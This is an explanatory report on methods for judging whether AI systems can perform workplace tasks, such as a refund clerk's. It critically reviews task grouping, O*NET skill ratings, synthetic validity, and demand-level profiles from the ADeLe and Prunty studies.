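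In a second experiment, Golikov and colleagues left the problems unchanged and gave the models several in one prompt, scoring only the last. The open-weight models became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew. The leading commercial systems lost less accuracy, although they were tested with only one sequence length because of the cost. If the shop used one of the weaker models, the model's performance on a refund might depend on how many other refunds it had already handled in the same session, which a description of the refund wouldn't include.

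Rewriting text therefore affects the best systems much less than it affected earlier ones, at least in mathematics. AI systems still had severe problems with pictures in July 2026. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) covers 17 kinds of visual task, such as counting the separate regions in an image, with five questions of each kind. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, answered nine of the 85 questions correctly (10.6%) and scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds. Claude Fable 5, which ranks highly on reasoning and coding tests, got 3.5%.

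All 17 kinds of question are easy for people, but a system that can solve hard problems may still fail at them. The six models also tended to succeed on different questions. Each kind had only five questions, so a difference between zero and two correct answers means little. But the weak overlap between models is a reason not to assume that tasks that are alike for one model are alike for another.

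Developers can improve a model's results on altered problems by training it on varied examples, which *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes as a common remedy. This may make the model perform more evenly across tasks of the same type, or it may only make the model good at the alterations that researchers have published. The assessor would have to invent new alterations to find out which.

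### Describing tasks by their attributes

One response is to record several attributes of each task, rather than assign it to a type, and work out how each attribute affects success. Farina and Wheaton (1971), in a later report of the *Development of a Taxonomy of Human Performance* series, tried this with human performance. They complained that a result from one task could safely be applied only to almost identical tasks. So they wrote 19 seven-point scales for features of a task's goal, stimuli, procedure and responses, and checked whether judges agreed when using them. They then had people rate tasks from published studies and compared the ratings with the performance figures from those studies. Using six scales, they found a multiple correlation of 0.82 between ratings and performance across 26 tasks, and 0.73 across 20 others.

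Those figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because a regression with six ratings and only 20 tasks will fit fairly well even if the ratings are meaningless. Farina and Wheaton acknowledged that the scales still had to be tested on results they hadn't been fitted to. In their model, performance depends on the operator as well as the task and the environment. So when an AI system replaces a person, the task's ratings can stay the same, but the assessor has to estimate again how much each one affects performance.

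AI forecasters most often classify tasks by how long a skilled person takes to complete them. But AI may be much more likely to succeed at a two-hour task with a clear goal and an automatic check than at a two-hour task in which the worker has to find out what the client wants. Clear tasks are also easier to turn into tests, and a benchmark made mostly of them could overstate how well AI would do real work, even if its tasks had the right range of lengths.

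A feature portfolio is meant to catch this. The assessor records many attributes for each task, such as how long it takes a person, what the labour costs, what a client would pay for the result, and how much a person had to tell the AI along the way. A statistical model estimates which attributes predict failure. Where the system fails much more often than the model predicts, the assessor looks for a missing attribute and adds it. (Researchers can also score each test item for how much of each skill it demands.)

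In the refund example, "involves a gift" could be one of the attributes. The assessor would see that the system fails on gifts and could recalculate its failure rate for January's mix of cases. This works only if somebody thought to record gifts and the test included enough of them. A portfolio also makes it harder to judge whether the test resembles real work. Most managers have some idea of how long their staff's tasks take, but hardly anyone knows how a job's tasks are distributed across eight attributes at once. Some attributes, such as how much help the AI will need, can't be known in advance.

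### Grouping tasks by recurring requirements

Another response is to keep the groups but let each task belong to several. *SkillFocus* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) does this to improve the written instructions that guide an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks using tools. (The paper calls the instructions a "skill" and the groups "capabilities", but this report uses both words differently.) Before the agent attempts any tasks, a language model reads their descriptions and lists what each one requires the agent to do. It merges two requirements if the same guidance would help with both. For 120 spreadsheet tasks, this produced 34 distinct requirements, and each task had about two and a half of them on average. For example, two tasks that look different, repairing a formula and summarising attendance, both require the agent to write an exact formula into specified cells, as do 87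 others.

The agent then attempts the tasks, and the method picks the requirement with the most unsolved work, calculated as *π*(1 − *q*), where *π* is the share of tasks that have the requirement and *q* is the agent's average score on them. A requirement found in 74% of tasks, on which the agent scores 50%, gets 0.37, while one found in 5% of tasks, on which it always fails, gets 0.05. A language model revises the instructions for the chosen requirement, and the method keeps the revision only if overall results improve.

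Wang and colleagues tested whether the groups mattered by replacing them and keeping the rest of the procedure the same. One alternative grouped tasks by their overall objective, operation and subject, and another by how the agent had behaved on its first attempts. A third shuffled the requirements among the tasks but kept the number of requirements per task and the number of tasks per requirement the same. The table gives the agent's percentage accuracy on new tasks in question answering, spreadsheets and research-level mathematics.

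| Source of the groups | Questions | Spreadsheets | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring requirements | 80.1 | 77.1 | 43.6 |
| Overall similarity | 61.3 | 68.9 | 25.8 |
| First attempts | 73.5 | 66.1 | 30.7 |
| Shuffled requirements | 69.0 | 59.6 | 23.4 |
| No instructions at all | 64.5 | 21.8 | 14.4 |

Shuffling lowered accuracy by 11.1, 17.5 and 20.2 points, so the benefit depended on which tasks shared a requirement, not just on the number and size of the groups. Grouping by overall similarity is closest to how a person would sort a job's tasks by eye. On question answering, it gave worse results than shuffling and slightly worse results than no instructions. Three separate attempts at listing requirements also assigned tasks in much the same way, so the groups are reproducible, although three runs of a language model could share the same mistakes.

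Wang and colleagues designed these experiments to improve agent performance through better instructions, and didn't test whether success on some tasks in a group predicts success on the others. They also used only one model to perform the tasks and one to revise the instructions. Still, some of their results are indirect evidence about whether the groups are uniform. The first revision they accepted for spreadsheets targeted the formula requirement. It fixed 42 of the 89 tasks in that group and broke one, a net gain of 46 points, compared with 16 points for the other tasks. This suggests that many failures within the group had a common cause. On a benchmark of instructions about format and wording, a revision aimed at a group of three tasks improved none of them, while the other tasks gained eight points.

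A direct test would be easy to add. An assessor could randomly split the tasks that share a requirement into two halves, then check whether a system's results on one half predict its results on the other better than they do when the tasks are grouped at random. The assessor would need to repeat the test for each new system and include unusual cases, such as gifts, that the original tests might have missed.

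## Deciding which skills a task type needs

After sorting the clerk's tasks into types, the assessor names the skill each type requires, which is the third of the four steps. For "writing to a customer", the refund table lists "explaining a decision clearly and tactfully". Most people could fill in the skill column in a few minutes, but an entry can mean two different things, and under one of those meanings it adds no information.

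### Two meanings of "skill"

An assessor who says that a system has the skill of explaining decisions tactfully may mean only that it writes good replies to customers. In this descriptive sense, the skill is just a summary of results. Using it to explain the good replies is circular, like the student doctor in Molière's play saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. The assessor could delete the skill column, check the system's results on each task type directly, and reach the same conclusion.

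The explanatory meaning is that something about the system causes the good replies and would also help with other work, such as explaining a rejected insurance claim. This claim covers tasks nobody has tried, so it could turn out to be false. O*NET defines an ability in this explanatory sense. The National Research Council describes it as a fairly lasting attribute that reflects a person's capability for a category of tasks. Hernández-Orallo's *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* also separates skills from abilities. It counts programming in Python or playing the guitar as a skill, and keeps "ability" for the more basic capacities, such as verbal or spatial ones, that let people acquire skills.

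An argument can easily begin with the descriptive meaning and end with the explanatory one:

1. The system wrote good replies to 300 refund requests.
2. So it can explain decisions tactfully.
3. Telling an injured customer that the shop won't pay compensation requires explaining a decision tactfully.
4. So the system can do that too.

If line 2 is only about refunds, it follows from line 1 but doesn't support line 4. To support line 4, line 2 has to be about tact in general, and 300 refund replies don't establish that.

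O*NET's developers made a similar inference when they drew up its list of skills. For the technical skills, they examined 48 job analyses and inferred 12 skills that enabled people to do the technical work, several of which no earlier research had named. They also took the stages of a standard model of problem-solving, such as gathering information and generating ideas, and made each stage a separate skill, despite considerable evidence that experts don't go through such stages when a problem is ill-defined. O*NET later dropped these problem-solving skills. The National Research Council found that the developers had never clearly defined "skill", and that "problem solving" appeared in four parts of the database, as an ability, a skill, a work style and an activity. A list of what people do at work can't show that the same skill is behind two jobs, although the 12 technical skills may all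 be real.

To show that a type of task needs a skill, someone has to measure the skill on another type of task, use that measure to predict results on the first, and check the prediction. The measure should also predict less well for types that don't need the skill. Otherwise it may only reflect how good each system is at most things.

Computers reached superhuman level at chess in the late 1990s. Hernández-Orallo points out that AI took about 20 more years to match people at Go, and that the programs that did so used a completely different approach. After the chess results, an observer could reasonably have credited computers with skill at planning ahead and predicted that they would soon do well at other board games, but that prediction would have failed.

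### How O*NET rates skills

Most people who use the method look up the skills in O*NET instead of running this kind of test. O*NET rates each skill in each occupation for importance, from 1 to 5, and for level, on a seven-point scale with examples of work at several points to guide the rater. Level is O*NET's closest measure of demand, meaning how much of a skill the work requires.

Eight trained analysts rate the 35 skills for each occupation, according to the O*NET Center. Workers used to do this. When researchers compared the two groups, workers gave higher ratings and agreed less with one another, but the researchers considered the differences too small to matter in practice. The National Research Council's *The Data Collection Program* (2010) explains that O*NET chose analysts partly because of cost. Psychologists and sociologists who advised the council disagreed about the choice. One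 argued that workers know their own jobs best, while another thought analysts lacked first-hand experience but considered workers among the least credible sources.

The analysts rate occupations from written materials, without watching or interviewing workers. For the 52 abilities, O*NET's researchers shortened these materials considerably. A panel of eight psychologists first decided which work activities and conditions were relevant to each ability. The researchers then removed any that workers had rated as unimportant and gave the analysts the rest. If the panel overlooked a connection between an activity and an ability, an analyst would have had little chance of noticing it.

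Analysts agree closely with one another. In the O*NET Center's *ONET Analyst Ratings of Occupational Abilities*, the reliability coefficient, for which 1 would be perfect consistency, is 0.95 for facilities managers on both scales. For transport and storage managers it is 0.98 for importance and 0.97 for level. These figures describe how consistently analysts rate the abilities of one occupation relative to each other, for example by putting a manager's need to understand speech above the need for strong arms. Such large differences are easy to agree on. Averaging over several raters also raises reliability. If *R* is the reliability of the average of *k* raters, the reliability of one rater is

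*R* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*).

If 0.95 is the figure for an average of eight analysts, a single analyst's reliability is about 0.70.

Agreement among analysts does not show that their ratings are correct. The National Research Council suggests that analysts may agree partly because the shortened materials they read have lost relevant information. Eight people who read the same summary of a clerk's work could all miss something the summary left out.

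The council also criticised the scales. Raters have to decide what level of a skill someone needs "to perform" the job, but the question doesn't say whether that means barely acceptably, averagely or very well. A shop that wants to replace a good clerk would need to know which. Some of the examples on the scales also confuse difficulty with subject matter. The example for a high level of reading comprehension is an article in a surgical journal, which a surgeon might find easy and a Nobel laureate in literature might find incomprehensible. On another scale, written comprehension, the example for level 6 is an instruction book for repairing missile guidance systems, where mistakes would be serious but the reading may not be especially hard. These scales could be even more misleading for AI. A language model trained on medical journals might cope with the surgical article but misread a clerk's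 hurried note to a colleague.

Importance and level are supposed to measure different things. Reading the customer's message correctly, for example, is essential to a refund but usually easy. Yet the correlation between the two ratings was 0.95 in O*NET's early trials and averaged 0.92 in a later analysis. Perhaps occupations where a skill is more important do tend to require a higher level of it. But raters may also be giving nearly the same answer to both questions, in which case a high level rating would be poor evidence that the work is demanding.

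In *The O\*NET content model*, Handel (2016) adds that the published scores are averages for a whole occupation, and that O\*NET treats differences between raters' answers as measurement error. A clerk who only refunds kettles would therefore get the same score as one who settles disputes over expensive jewellery, if both belonged to the same occupation. Handel also finds gaps, duplication and vague wording, but notes that the ratings generally correlate sensibly with wages, which is some evidence that they capture real differences between occupations. It is weaker evidence about particular skills, because an early analysis found that the skill ratings mostly varied along three broad dimensions (cognitive, organisational and technical). The 35 ratings therefore contain much less information than 35 independent measurements would.

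Researchers keep using O*NET because the National Academies, the parent body of the National Research Council, knew of no close substitute in the United States. It is a reasonable place to get a first list of skills, but all of its skill ratings are people's judgements about work. Nobody checked those judgements by, for example, giving the clerks a test of tact and seeing whether those with low scores wrote worse replies.

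### Linking tasks to AI benchmarks

Someone who wants to assess AI then has to connect the skills to tests that AI systems have taken. In an influential 2021 paper, Tolan and colleagues linked 59 general work tasks to 14 cognitive abilities, and linked those abilities to 328 AI benchmarks. Connecting tasks to benchmarks through abilities let them estimate how relevant AI research was to a task even if nobody had built an AI system for it.

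The 14 skills come from earlier work by Hernández-Orallo and Vold, who merged lists from human psychology, animal research and AI. They include visual processing, planning, communication, navigation and judging one's own confidence. Hernández-Orallo and Vold kept two skills separate if a person, animal or machine could conceivably master one and fail at the other. This rule suits AI better than grouping skills that tend to occur together in people, though it depends on what the researchers can conceive of.

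Researchers have used questionnaires and other ways of collecting expert opinion to decide which skills each benchmark involves, and similar methods to decide which skills each task requires. A benchmark can involve several skills, and a skill can appear in many benchmarks. Let *r*ₘ be the amount of research activity on benchmark *m*, *b*ₖₘ be how strongly that benchmark involves skill *k*, and *a*ₜₖ be how much task *t* requires that skill. In its simplest form, the score for task *t* is the sum of *a*ₜₖ*b*ₖₘ*r*ₘ over all skills and benchmarks.

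The quantity *r* measures research activity, such as the number of papers that mention a benchmark, rather than how well any system did on it. Hernández-Orallo explains that nobody could sensibly average the performance figures. One benchmark might report 90% of images recognised, another 72% of pronouns resolved, and a third 570 points at Pac-Man, and the best results often came from different systems. Counting papers avoids this problem, but a high count doesn't mean that systems perform well. Researchers may write hundreds of papers about a benchmark because every system fails at it, and lose interest once one succeeds. A high score for "read the request" would therefore show that researchers were working on the skills it needs, but the shop still wouldn't know whether any system had them.

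Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, started from what people use AI for. They took a short list of tasks that a Danish study of 11 occupations had rated as ones ChatGPT could speed up considerably. Working separately, they each grouped the tasks by the thinking involved and the kind of output, then discussed the groups until they agreed on six "capabilities". Next they took the 100 O*NET tasks that appeared most often in over four million prompts to Anthropic's Claude. These tasks made up just over half of the use in that dataset. They matched each task to one or more capabilities and wrote a sample prompt for every match to check that it was plausible. Finally, they looked for a benchmark for each capability.

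| Capability | Share of use in the 100 tasks | Benchmark used to compare models |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | People vote on web pages that models build |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | None found |
| Generating text and ideas | 25.5% | People vote on creative writing |
| Finding information | 16.6% | Short factual questions |
| Summarising | 16.6% | Answers checked against source documents |
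| Structuring data | 4.0% | None found |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a task can need several capabilities. Correcting errors in software, for example, counts as both technical assistance and reviewing work.

The most useful result is the empty cell for reviewing work. If more than half of this use involves checking or improving something, and no widely used benchmark tests that, an assessor can't fill in the fourth step for much of what people ask AI to do. An assessor can find such gaps as long as the six groups divide the work sensibly, even if they aren't real underlying skills.

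The other cells are easier to misread. Miller and Tang define technical assistance to include diagnosing hardware faults, but the benchmark they chose covers only building web pages. If someone concludes from a high score that a model is good at technical assistance, and can therefore work out why a till won't print, they are repeating the mistake in the argument about tact. Miller and Tang acknowledge that they haven't validated a set of tests for any of the six.

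They also present the match with the 100 tasks as support for their groups, but this support is weak. The same two people made the groups and did the matching, and groups as broad as "generating text and ideas" would fit most office work. Both sets of tasks also came from work in which AI was already useful. A skill that AI lacks completely would be unlikely to appear in them, because few people would keep asking for help that AI couldn't give.

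### Measuring the link in human workers

Personnel psychologists have a method that replaces some of these judgements with measurements. To find out whether a test is useful for hiring, an employer would normally give it to many people in one job and compare their scores with how well they work. Small firms rarely have enough people in the same job. In 1952 the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a solution that he called synthetic validity, which combines evidence from parts of many jobs:

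1. Divide a range of existing jobs into components that recur across them, such as applying written rules or dealing with the public.
2. Give workers in those jobs a set of tests, measure how well they do each component, and estimate how strongly each test predicts each component.
3. Find out which components the new job has, and how much each one matters.
4. Combine the estimates to predict performance in the new job.

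A person's predicted performance in the new job is ∑ⱼ *w*ⱼ ∑ₖ *b*ⱼₖ*x*ₖ, where *x*ₖ is the person's score on test *k*, *b*ⱼₖ is the weight of that test in predicting component *j*, and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that component in the job. The total weight of test *k* is therefore ∑ⱼ *w*ⱼ*b*ⱼₖ.

Suppose the shop creates a new job of returns clerk, and earlier studies of other jobs gave the following invented weights.

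| Component | Weight in the new job | Weight of a reading test | Weight of an accuracy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying written rules | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Writing to customers | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Handling payments | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The reading test gets a total weight of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.37, and the accuracy test gets 0.23. The shop has never employed a returns clerk, but it can use these weights to predict an applicant's performance. If all scores are in standard deviations from the average, an applicant who scores 1 in reading and 0 in accuracy has a predicted performance of 0.37.

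Synthetic validity differs from O*NET in the second step. In O*NET, an analyst decides that writing to customers requires reading comprehension. In synthetic validity, a reading test gets a high weight for writing to customers only if people who scored higher on it also wrote better to customers. The National Research Council once suggested that O*NET might save money by calculating its ability ratings from workers' ratings of activities, using past associations between the two. This resembles synthetic validity, but it would only predict the ratings analysts would have given.

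In a large project around 1990, the US Army tested synthetic validity, a method meant for predicting performance in jobs without data. Formulas assembled from components predicted soldiers' performance in a job almost as well as formulas fitted to data from that job. But a formula assembled for one job predicted performance in other jobs nearly as well, so the accuracy of the predictions was only weak evidence that the researchers had matched the right tests to the right components.

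People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so an employer who tests reading when the job needs reasoning will still choose fairly good workers. An assessor of AI can't rely on this, because some systems that solve hard mathematics problems fail at visual puzzles that nearly everyone can do. If the assessor names the wrong skill for a task, the system's score on that skill may be almost useless for predicting how well it will do the task. The link between tasks and skills therefore needs more careful checking for AI than for people, although so far it has mostly had less.

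Synthetic validity also has limits. Researchers need good measures of how well people do each component, but often have only supervisors' opinions. Someone still has to judge which components the new job has and how much they matter. The formula also lets strength in one skill make up for any weakness in another. An applicant two standard deviations above average in reading and three below in accuracy gets 0.74 − 0.69, or 0.05, slightly better than average, even though a shop wouldn't want that person issuing refunds. The people in these studies already had jobs, so almost all of them had the basic skills employers take for granted. The weights are therefore no guide to a worker who lacks one of those skills altogether, as an AI system might.

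For AI, researchers would have to estimate new weights from AI systems. This would be easier in some ways than with people, because researchers could run every system on thousands of tasks, even the systems no employer would accept. But they might have only 30 or so systems to compare, many with similar training data and methods. Estimates of separate weights for 14 skills would be very unreliable with so few systems.

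### When AI does the task another way

Lists of skills, like lists of tasks, describe how people do the work, and AI may reach the same result another way. Hernández-Orallo points out that a list may also divide skills wrongly, by combining skills that merely occur together in people or by separating similar skills because people happen to use different mental mechanisms for them.

A system may succeed at a task without every skill listed for it. It may also fail with all of them, because analysts can leave out things every clerk can do. Hernández-Orallo's example is understanding an order from the boss.

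Engineers sometimes avoid the problem by starting from the machine's design. Avrin, in *Assessing artificial intelligence capabilities*, gives the example of a robot that finds and fetches an object. It has to work out where it is, map its surroundings, navigate, avoid obstacles, recognise the object and grasp it. Identifiable parts of the robot perform each function, so engineers can test each one separately. The list is right for that robot, but a different design may need different functions. A robot arm fixed above a conveyor belt, for example, could fetch things without a map. This approach is harder to use with a language model because the model has no separate part for tact that engineers could test on its own.

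Another answer is to base the requirement on the task itself. Suppose two refund requests are identical except for the delivery date, and only one should be refunded. Any person or machine that reliably decides both correctly must take the delivery date into account, whatever their internal workings. The same applies to any other fact that, by itself, changes the correct outcome. The resulting requirements are narrow, such as using the delivery date or keeping to a promise made ten messages earlier, and an assessor would need many of them to cover what people mean by "judgement". But each one is easy to test by changing the fact and seeing whether the decision changes.

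For broader skills, an assessor can look for existing systems whose performance on the task doesn't match their skills. If a system fails a good test of tact but reliably writes replies that customers find tactful, either the skill isn't necessary or the test doesn't measure it in that system. If several systems have every listed skill and still fail at the task, the list is probably incomplete. An assessor can also change what a system can use. Phi-2, for example, coped with altered word problems once it could write a program to do the arithmetic, so the list should require accurate arithmetic by any means rather than accurate mental arithmetic.

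These last two checks require running AI systems on the task, and an assessor who can do that has less need for a list of the skills involved. The list matters most for tasks that are too slow, expensive or dangerous to try. For those, the assessor has to assume that a requirement confirmed on tasks that are easier to test also holds for the untested one. This is more plausible when the requirement has already held across several types of task and several differently built systems.

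## Measuring skills from test results

After naming the skills a job needs, an assessor has to find out whether an AI system has them. Skills can't be observed directly, so the assessor infers them from which test items the system gets right and wrong. A percentage score isn't enough for this. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that scored 79.8% on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. That score doesn't distinguish the easiest problem from the hardest, so it's little help in predicting performance on either. It also extrapolates poorly to other mathematics tests.

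Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, compare measuring a skill from test results to measuring an athlete's ability in the high jump. If an athlete has cleared 85% of her attempts, we can't predict her next jump without knowing how high the bars were. If she reliably clears two metres and fails above that, we can predict she will fail at three. In a skill test, the height of the bar corresponds to how much of the skill an item demands.

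### Finding the level at which a system fails

Zhou and colleagues call their method ADeLe (annotated demand levels). They wrote rubrics for 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover skills (which they call capabilities), such as logical reasoning and working out what other people think. They adapted these from the list that Tolan and colleagues used to link work tasks to benchmarks. Tolan's team recorded only whether a task needed a skill, while the new rubrics measure how much of it the task needs. Five more scales cover areas of knowledge.

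In a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. To predict that Sally will look in the basket, a system must track her false belief. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this test item might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for reasoning about quantities.

The last two of the 18 scales cover things that make an item harder without requiring more skill. One is volume. A system that adds two numbers correctly 95% of the time will get ten out of ten sums right only 60% of the time, although each sum is no harder. The other is how unusual the item is, because a system may have memorised the answer to a common one. Zhou and colleagues separately rate how hard the answer is to guess, since a system with no skill can get a multiple-choice question right by chance.

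The researchers had a language model apply the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks, which gave 289,944 ratings, and checked that its ratings agreed with people's. They then tested 15 language models on the items. For each model and each scale, they plotted the share of items the model got right at each level of demand. The curve generally falls as demand rises, and the level of demand at which it falls gives the model's skill level.

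Suppose a system gets 95% of items right at level 2 of some skill, 80% at level 3 and 30% at level 4. If the assessor defines the system's skill level as the level at which it gets 50% of items right, that level is about 3.6. A shop that wanted 95% reliability before letting the system pay refunds would have to treat its skill level as 2.

Once every skill has a level, the assessor can compare a system's profile with an item's. Zhou and colleagues describe a system with levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four skills, and an item that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because the item demands level 4 on the second skill and the system has only level 2. The comparison also explains the failure, which a percentage score can't do. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, the version published in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) add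 that many charts of AI "capabilities" only show percentages for different subjects. They argue that a score measures a capability only if researchers define it against the demands or difficulty of the items.

### How well demand levels predict results

Zhou and colleagues train a separate statistical predictor for each language model, which predicts results better than comparing the two profiles does. The predictor learns from the model's past results, using the 18 demand levels and the guessing rating as inputs. They score it by the probability that it gives a higher chance of success to an item the model got right than to one it got wrong. The score would be 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect predictor.

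The ADeLe Team, which developed the method, reports that the predictor scored 0.78 to 0.88 on new items from tasks it had seen, with an average of 0.82 across the 15 models. On tasks it had never seen, it scored 0.73 to 0.85, with an average of 0.80. Zhou and colleagues report that predictors based on the text of the items did worse, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

The small drop from 0.82 to 0.80 is good evidence that demand ratings carry over from one task to another, as the four-step method requires. But with a score of 0.80, when the predictor compares a success with a failure, it rates the failure as more likely to succeed one time in five. A shop could use such predictions to decide which refunds a person should check first, but not to eliminate human checks.

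The predictions are weaker evidence that the 18 scales measure the right skills. Zhou and colleagues say that volume, unusualness and guessing, none of which is a skill, account for an important part of the predictions' success. The ADeLe Team says the initial choice of skills matters little as long as researchers fit predictive models and select the dimensions that matter for each system. If so, several lists could predict equally well, and an assessor couldn't tell from the predictions which one describes the skills the systems have. The 15 models are also old. The newest include OpenAI's o1, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since.

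### Eighteen skills become eight

Prunty and colleagues use demand ratings to help organisations choose AI systems for particular kinds of work. Their 18 skills differ from ADeLe's scales. They chose basic skills that employers take for granted in adults but can't assume in a machine, such as remembering past events, switching between tasks, recognising emotions, and object permanence (knowing that things still exist when they are out of sight). They left out specialist skills that distinguish one worker from another. On each scale, they intended level 1 to be a demand most adults could meet and level 5 to be one that only a small minority could.

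Prunty and colleagues assembled items from 22 existing benchmarks and had two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rate how much each item demands each of 18 skills. The two models' ratings were almost uncorrelated for attention control (0.09) and for prospective memory (−0.03), which is remembering to do what one had planned. The researchers dropped both skills. For the other 16, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.81.

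To reassure readers about the weaker correlations, they point out that the raters were within one level of each other on at least 74% of items for every remaining skill. This isn't very reassuring, because the raters were that close on 79% and 82% of items for the two skills they dropped. Most demands in these benchmarks are low, and two raters who chose between levels 1 and 2 at random would always be within one level of each other.

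A skill that is dropped because raters disagree about it can still be necessary at work. For example, a clerk who promises to check on a refund again on Friday needs prospective memory. In a later survey by Prunty and colleagues, workers gave about 7% of their importance points to the two missing skills.

The researchers then merged the remaining 16 skills into eight broader dimensions, because items that demanded one skill often demanded certain others. For example, planning, knowing how to carry out a learned procedure, imagining future events and finding one's way around became one dimension, "action planning and simulation". If every item that needs planning also needs navigation, a system's failures don't show which of the two it lacks. Merging avoids this problem, but the groups reflect how existing benchmarks combine skills, and the skills in a group may not be alike. In their later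 calculations, Prunty and colleagues give every skill in a dimension the same level, so if a system plans well but navigates badly, a shop that only needs planning will underestimate the system.

After they removed 41 items with invalid ratings, 19,535 items remained.

### From averaging to the weakest link

Most items demand several skills at once, so Prunty and colleagues needed a rule for how the skills combine. Let *c*ₖ be a system's level on skill *k*, and let *D*ₖ be the item's demand for that skill. Both are on a logarithmic scale, where each extra level multiplies the difficulty by about 2.7. The margin is

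*m*ₖ = *c*ₖ − *D*ₖ.

A positive margin means that the system has more of the skill than the item demands. Skills that the item doesn't demand drop out. The margins for the other *K* skills combine into a single number,

*z* = *α* − (1/*τ*) ln[(1/*K*) ∑ₖ exp(−*τm*ₖ)],

and the probability of success is 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)). The constant *α* raises or lowers the chance of success on every item. The parameter *τ* sets how far strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. As *τ* approaches zero, *z* approaches *α* plus the average margin, so strengths and weaknesses balance out. As *τ* becomes very large, *z* approaches *α* plus the smallest margin, and only the weakest skill matters. The four-step method assumes something close to the weakest link, because it requires every skill on the list. Synthetic validity, which adds up weighted scores, is close to averaging.

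Suppose a refund request requires level 1 in language and level 2 in planning, and a system has level 4 in language but level 1 in planning. The margins are 3 and −1. With *α* = 0 and *τ* = 1, the average of exp(−3) and exp(1) is 1.38, so *z* is −ln 1.38, or −0.33, and the probability of success is 42%. The table shows how this probability changes with the rule and with improvements to either skill.

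| System | Averaging | *τ* = 1 | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language 4, planning 1 | 73% | 42% | 27% |
| Language raised to 6 | 88% | 42% | 27% |
| Planning raised to 3 | 88% | 83% | 73% |

Under averaging, improving either skill gives a developer the same benefit, but under the other two rules, better language hardly helps. Even an assessor who knew both skill levels exactly would need to know which rule applies to tell whether the original system succeeds on about three-quarters of such requests or a quarter.

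The assessor knows which items a system passed and failed, and has to infer its skills from those results. If the system does well on items that demand a lot of language skill but fails whenever the demand for planning rises, the most likely explanation is poor planning. Prunty and colleagues use Bayesian statistics to infer all the skills together. This gives a range of plausible levels for each skill, which is wider where the items provide less information.

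However, the test results cannot determine the overall level of a system's skills. If someone adds 1 to every skill level and subtracts 1 from *α*, every prediction stays the same. To deal with this, Prunty and colleagues estimate one value of *α* for all the systems they test, which lets them compare those systems with each other. But the levels have no absolute meaning and could shift if another system were added. A planning level of 4, for example, therefore doesn't prove that a system plans well enough to handle refunds.

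### A test on simulated agents

Nobody knows the true skills of a real AI system, so Prunty and colleagues checked their method on 20 simulated agents whose skills they had chosen. They simulated each agent's answers, estimated its skills from them, and compared the estimates with the true levels. With *τ* = 1, the mean correlation over the eight dimensions was 0.84, and the lowest was 0.76. With averaging, the lowest correlation was 0.61, because skills that nearly every item requires were hard to tell apart.

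Prunty and colleagues chose *τ* = 1 for the real systems because of these results. But the results only show that skills are easier to estimate if they combine in this way, and real systems may combine them differently. The researchers acknowledge that they used the same assumptions to simulate the answers and to estimate the skills, so their test could not show whether real systems follow the rule.

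The simulated agents' skill levels were also less extreme, ranging from 1.08 to 4.60, while the estimates for six real systems from Google and OpenAI ranged from −0.51 to 6.34. No item demanded level 5 on any dimension, so the highest estimates are extrapolations beyond the hardest items. The table gives each system's accuracy and its estimated levels on three of the eight dimensions.

| System | Items correct | Factual memory | Planning | Object permanence |
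|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.3% | 6.25 | 4.25 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.4% | 6.12 | 2.37 | 0.11 |
| o4-mini | 61.8% | 6.34 | 1.63 | −0.10 |
| GPT-5-nano | 56.0% | 6.17 | 1.34 | −0.34 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.7% | 5.73 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.8% | 2.95 | 2.31 | 1.58 |

Most of the systems were strong in factual memory, language and social understanding, and weak in reasoning about objects. The best system stood out for its planning rather than its knowledge. Much of this is plausible, but it is odd that Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the last row, got the fewest items right yet has by far the highest level of object permanence. It may really be better at keeping track of hidden objects, or the calculation may have attributed some of its failures to poor memory while attributing similar failures in the other five systems to poor object permanence. New items that demand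 object permanence and very little else would help to settle this.

### What 410 workers said their jobs need

To match these profiles to jobs, an assessor would ideally rate workplace tasks with the same rubrics as the test items. Prunty and colleagues considered this impractical because employees would have to rate individual pieces of work across everything they do, and most jobs have no ready-made set of tasks for a language model to rate. Instead, they surveyed workers in six broad areas, including warehouses, programming and customer service, and kept 410 of the 539 responses after quality checks.

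Each worker chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18, such as checking, analysing data and building rapport. For each activity, the worker imagined equipping a robot helper, picked the five skills it would need most, and divided 100 points among them. If *w*ₖ is the share of points that skill *k* received for an activity, a system's suitability score for that activity is, on the logarithmic scale,

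log *S* = ∑ₖ *w*ₖ*c*ₖ.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score for all 18 activities, and Gemini 3 Flash came second. The other four systems' scores overlapped, and their order changed little between activities, except in social activities such as building rapport, where GPT-4o-mini did relatively well. When Prunty and colleagues tried other ways of combining the skills, Gemini 3.1 Pro still came first for 17 of the 18 activities every time.

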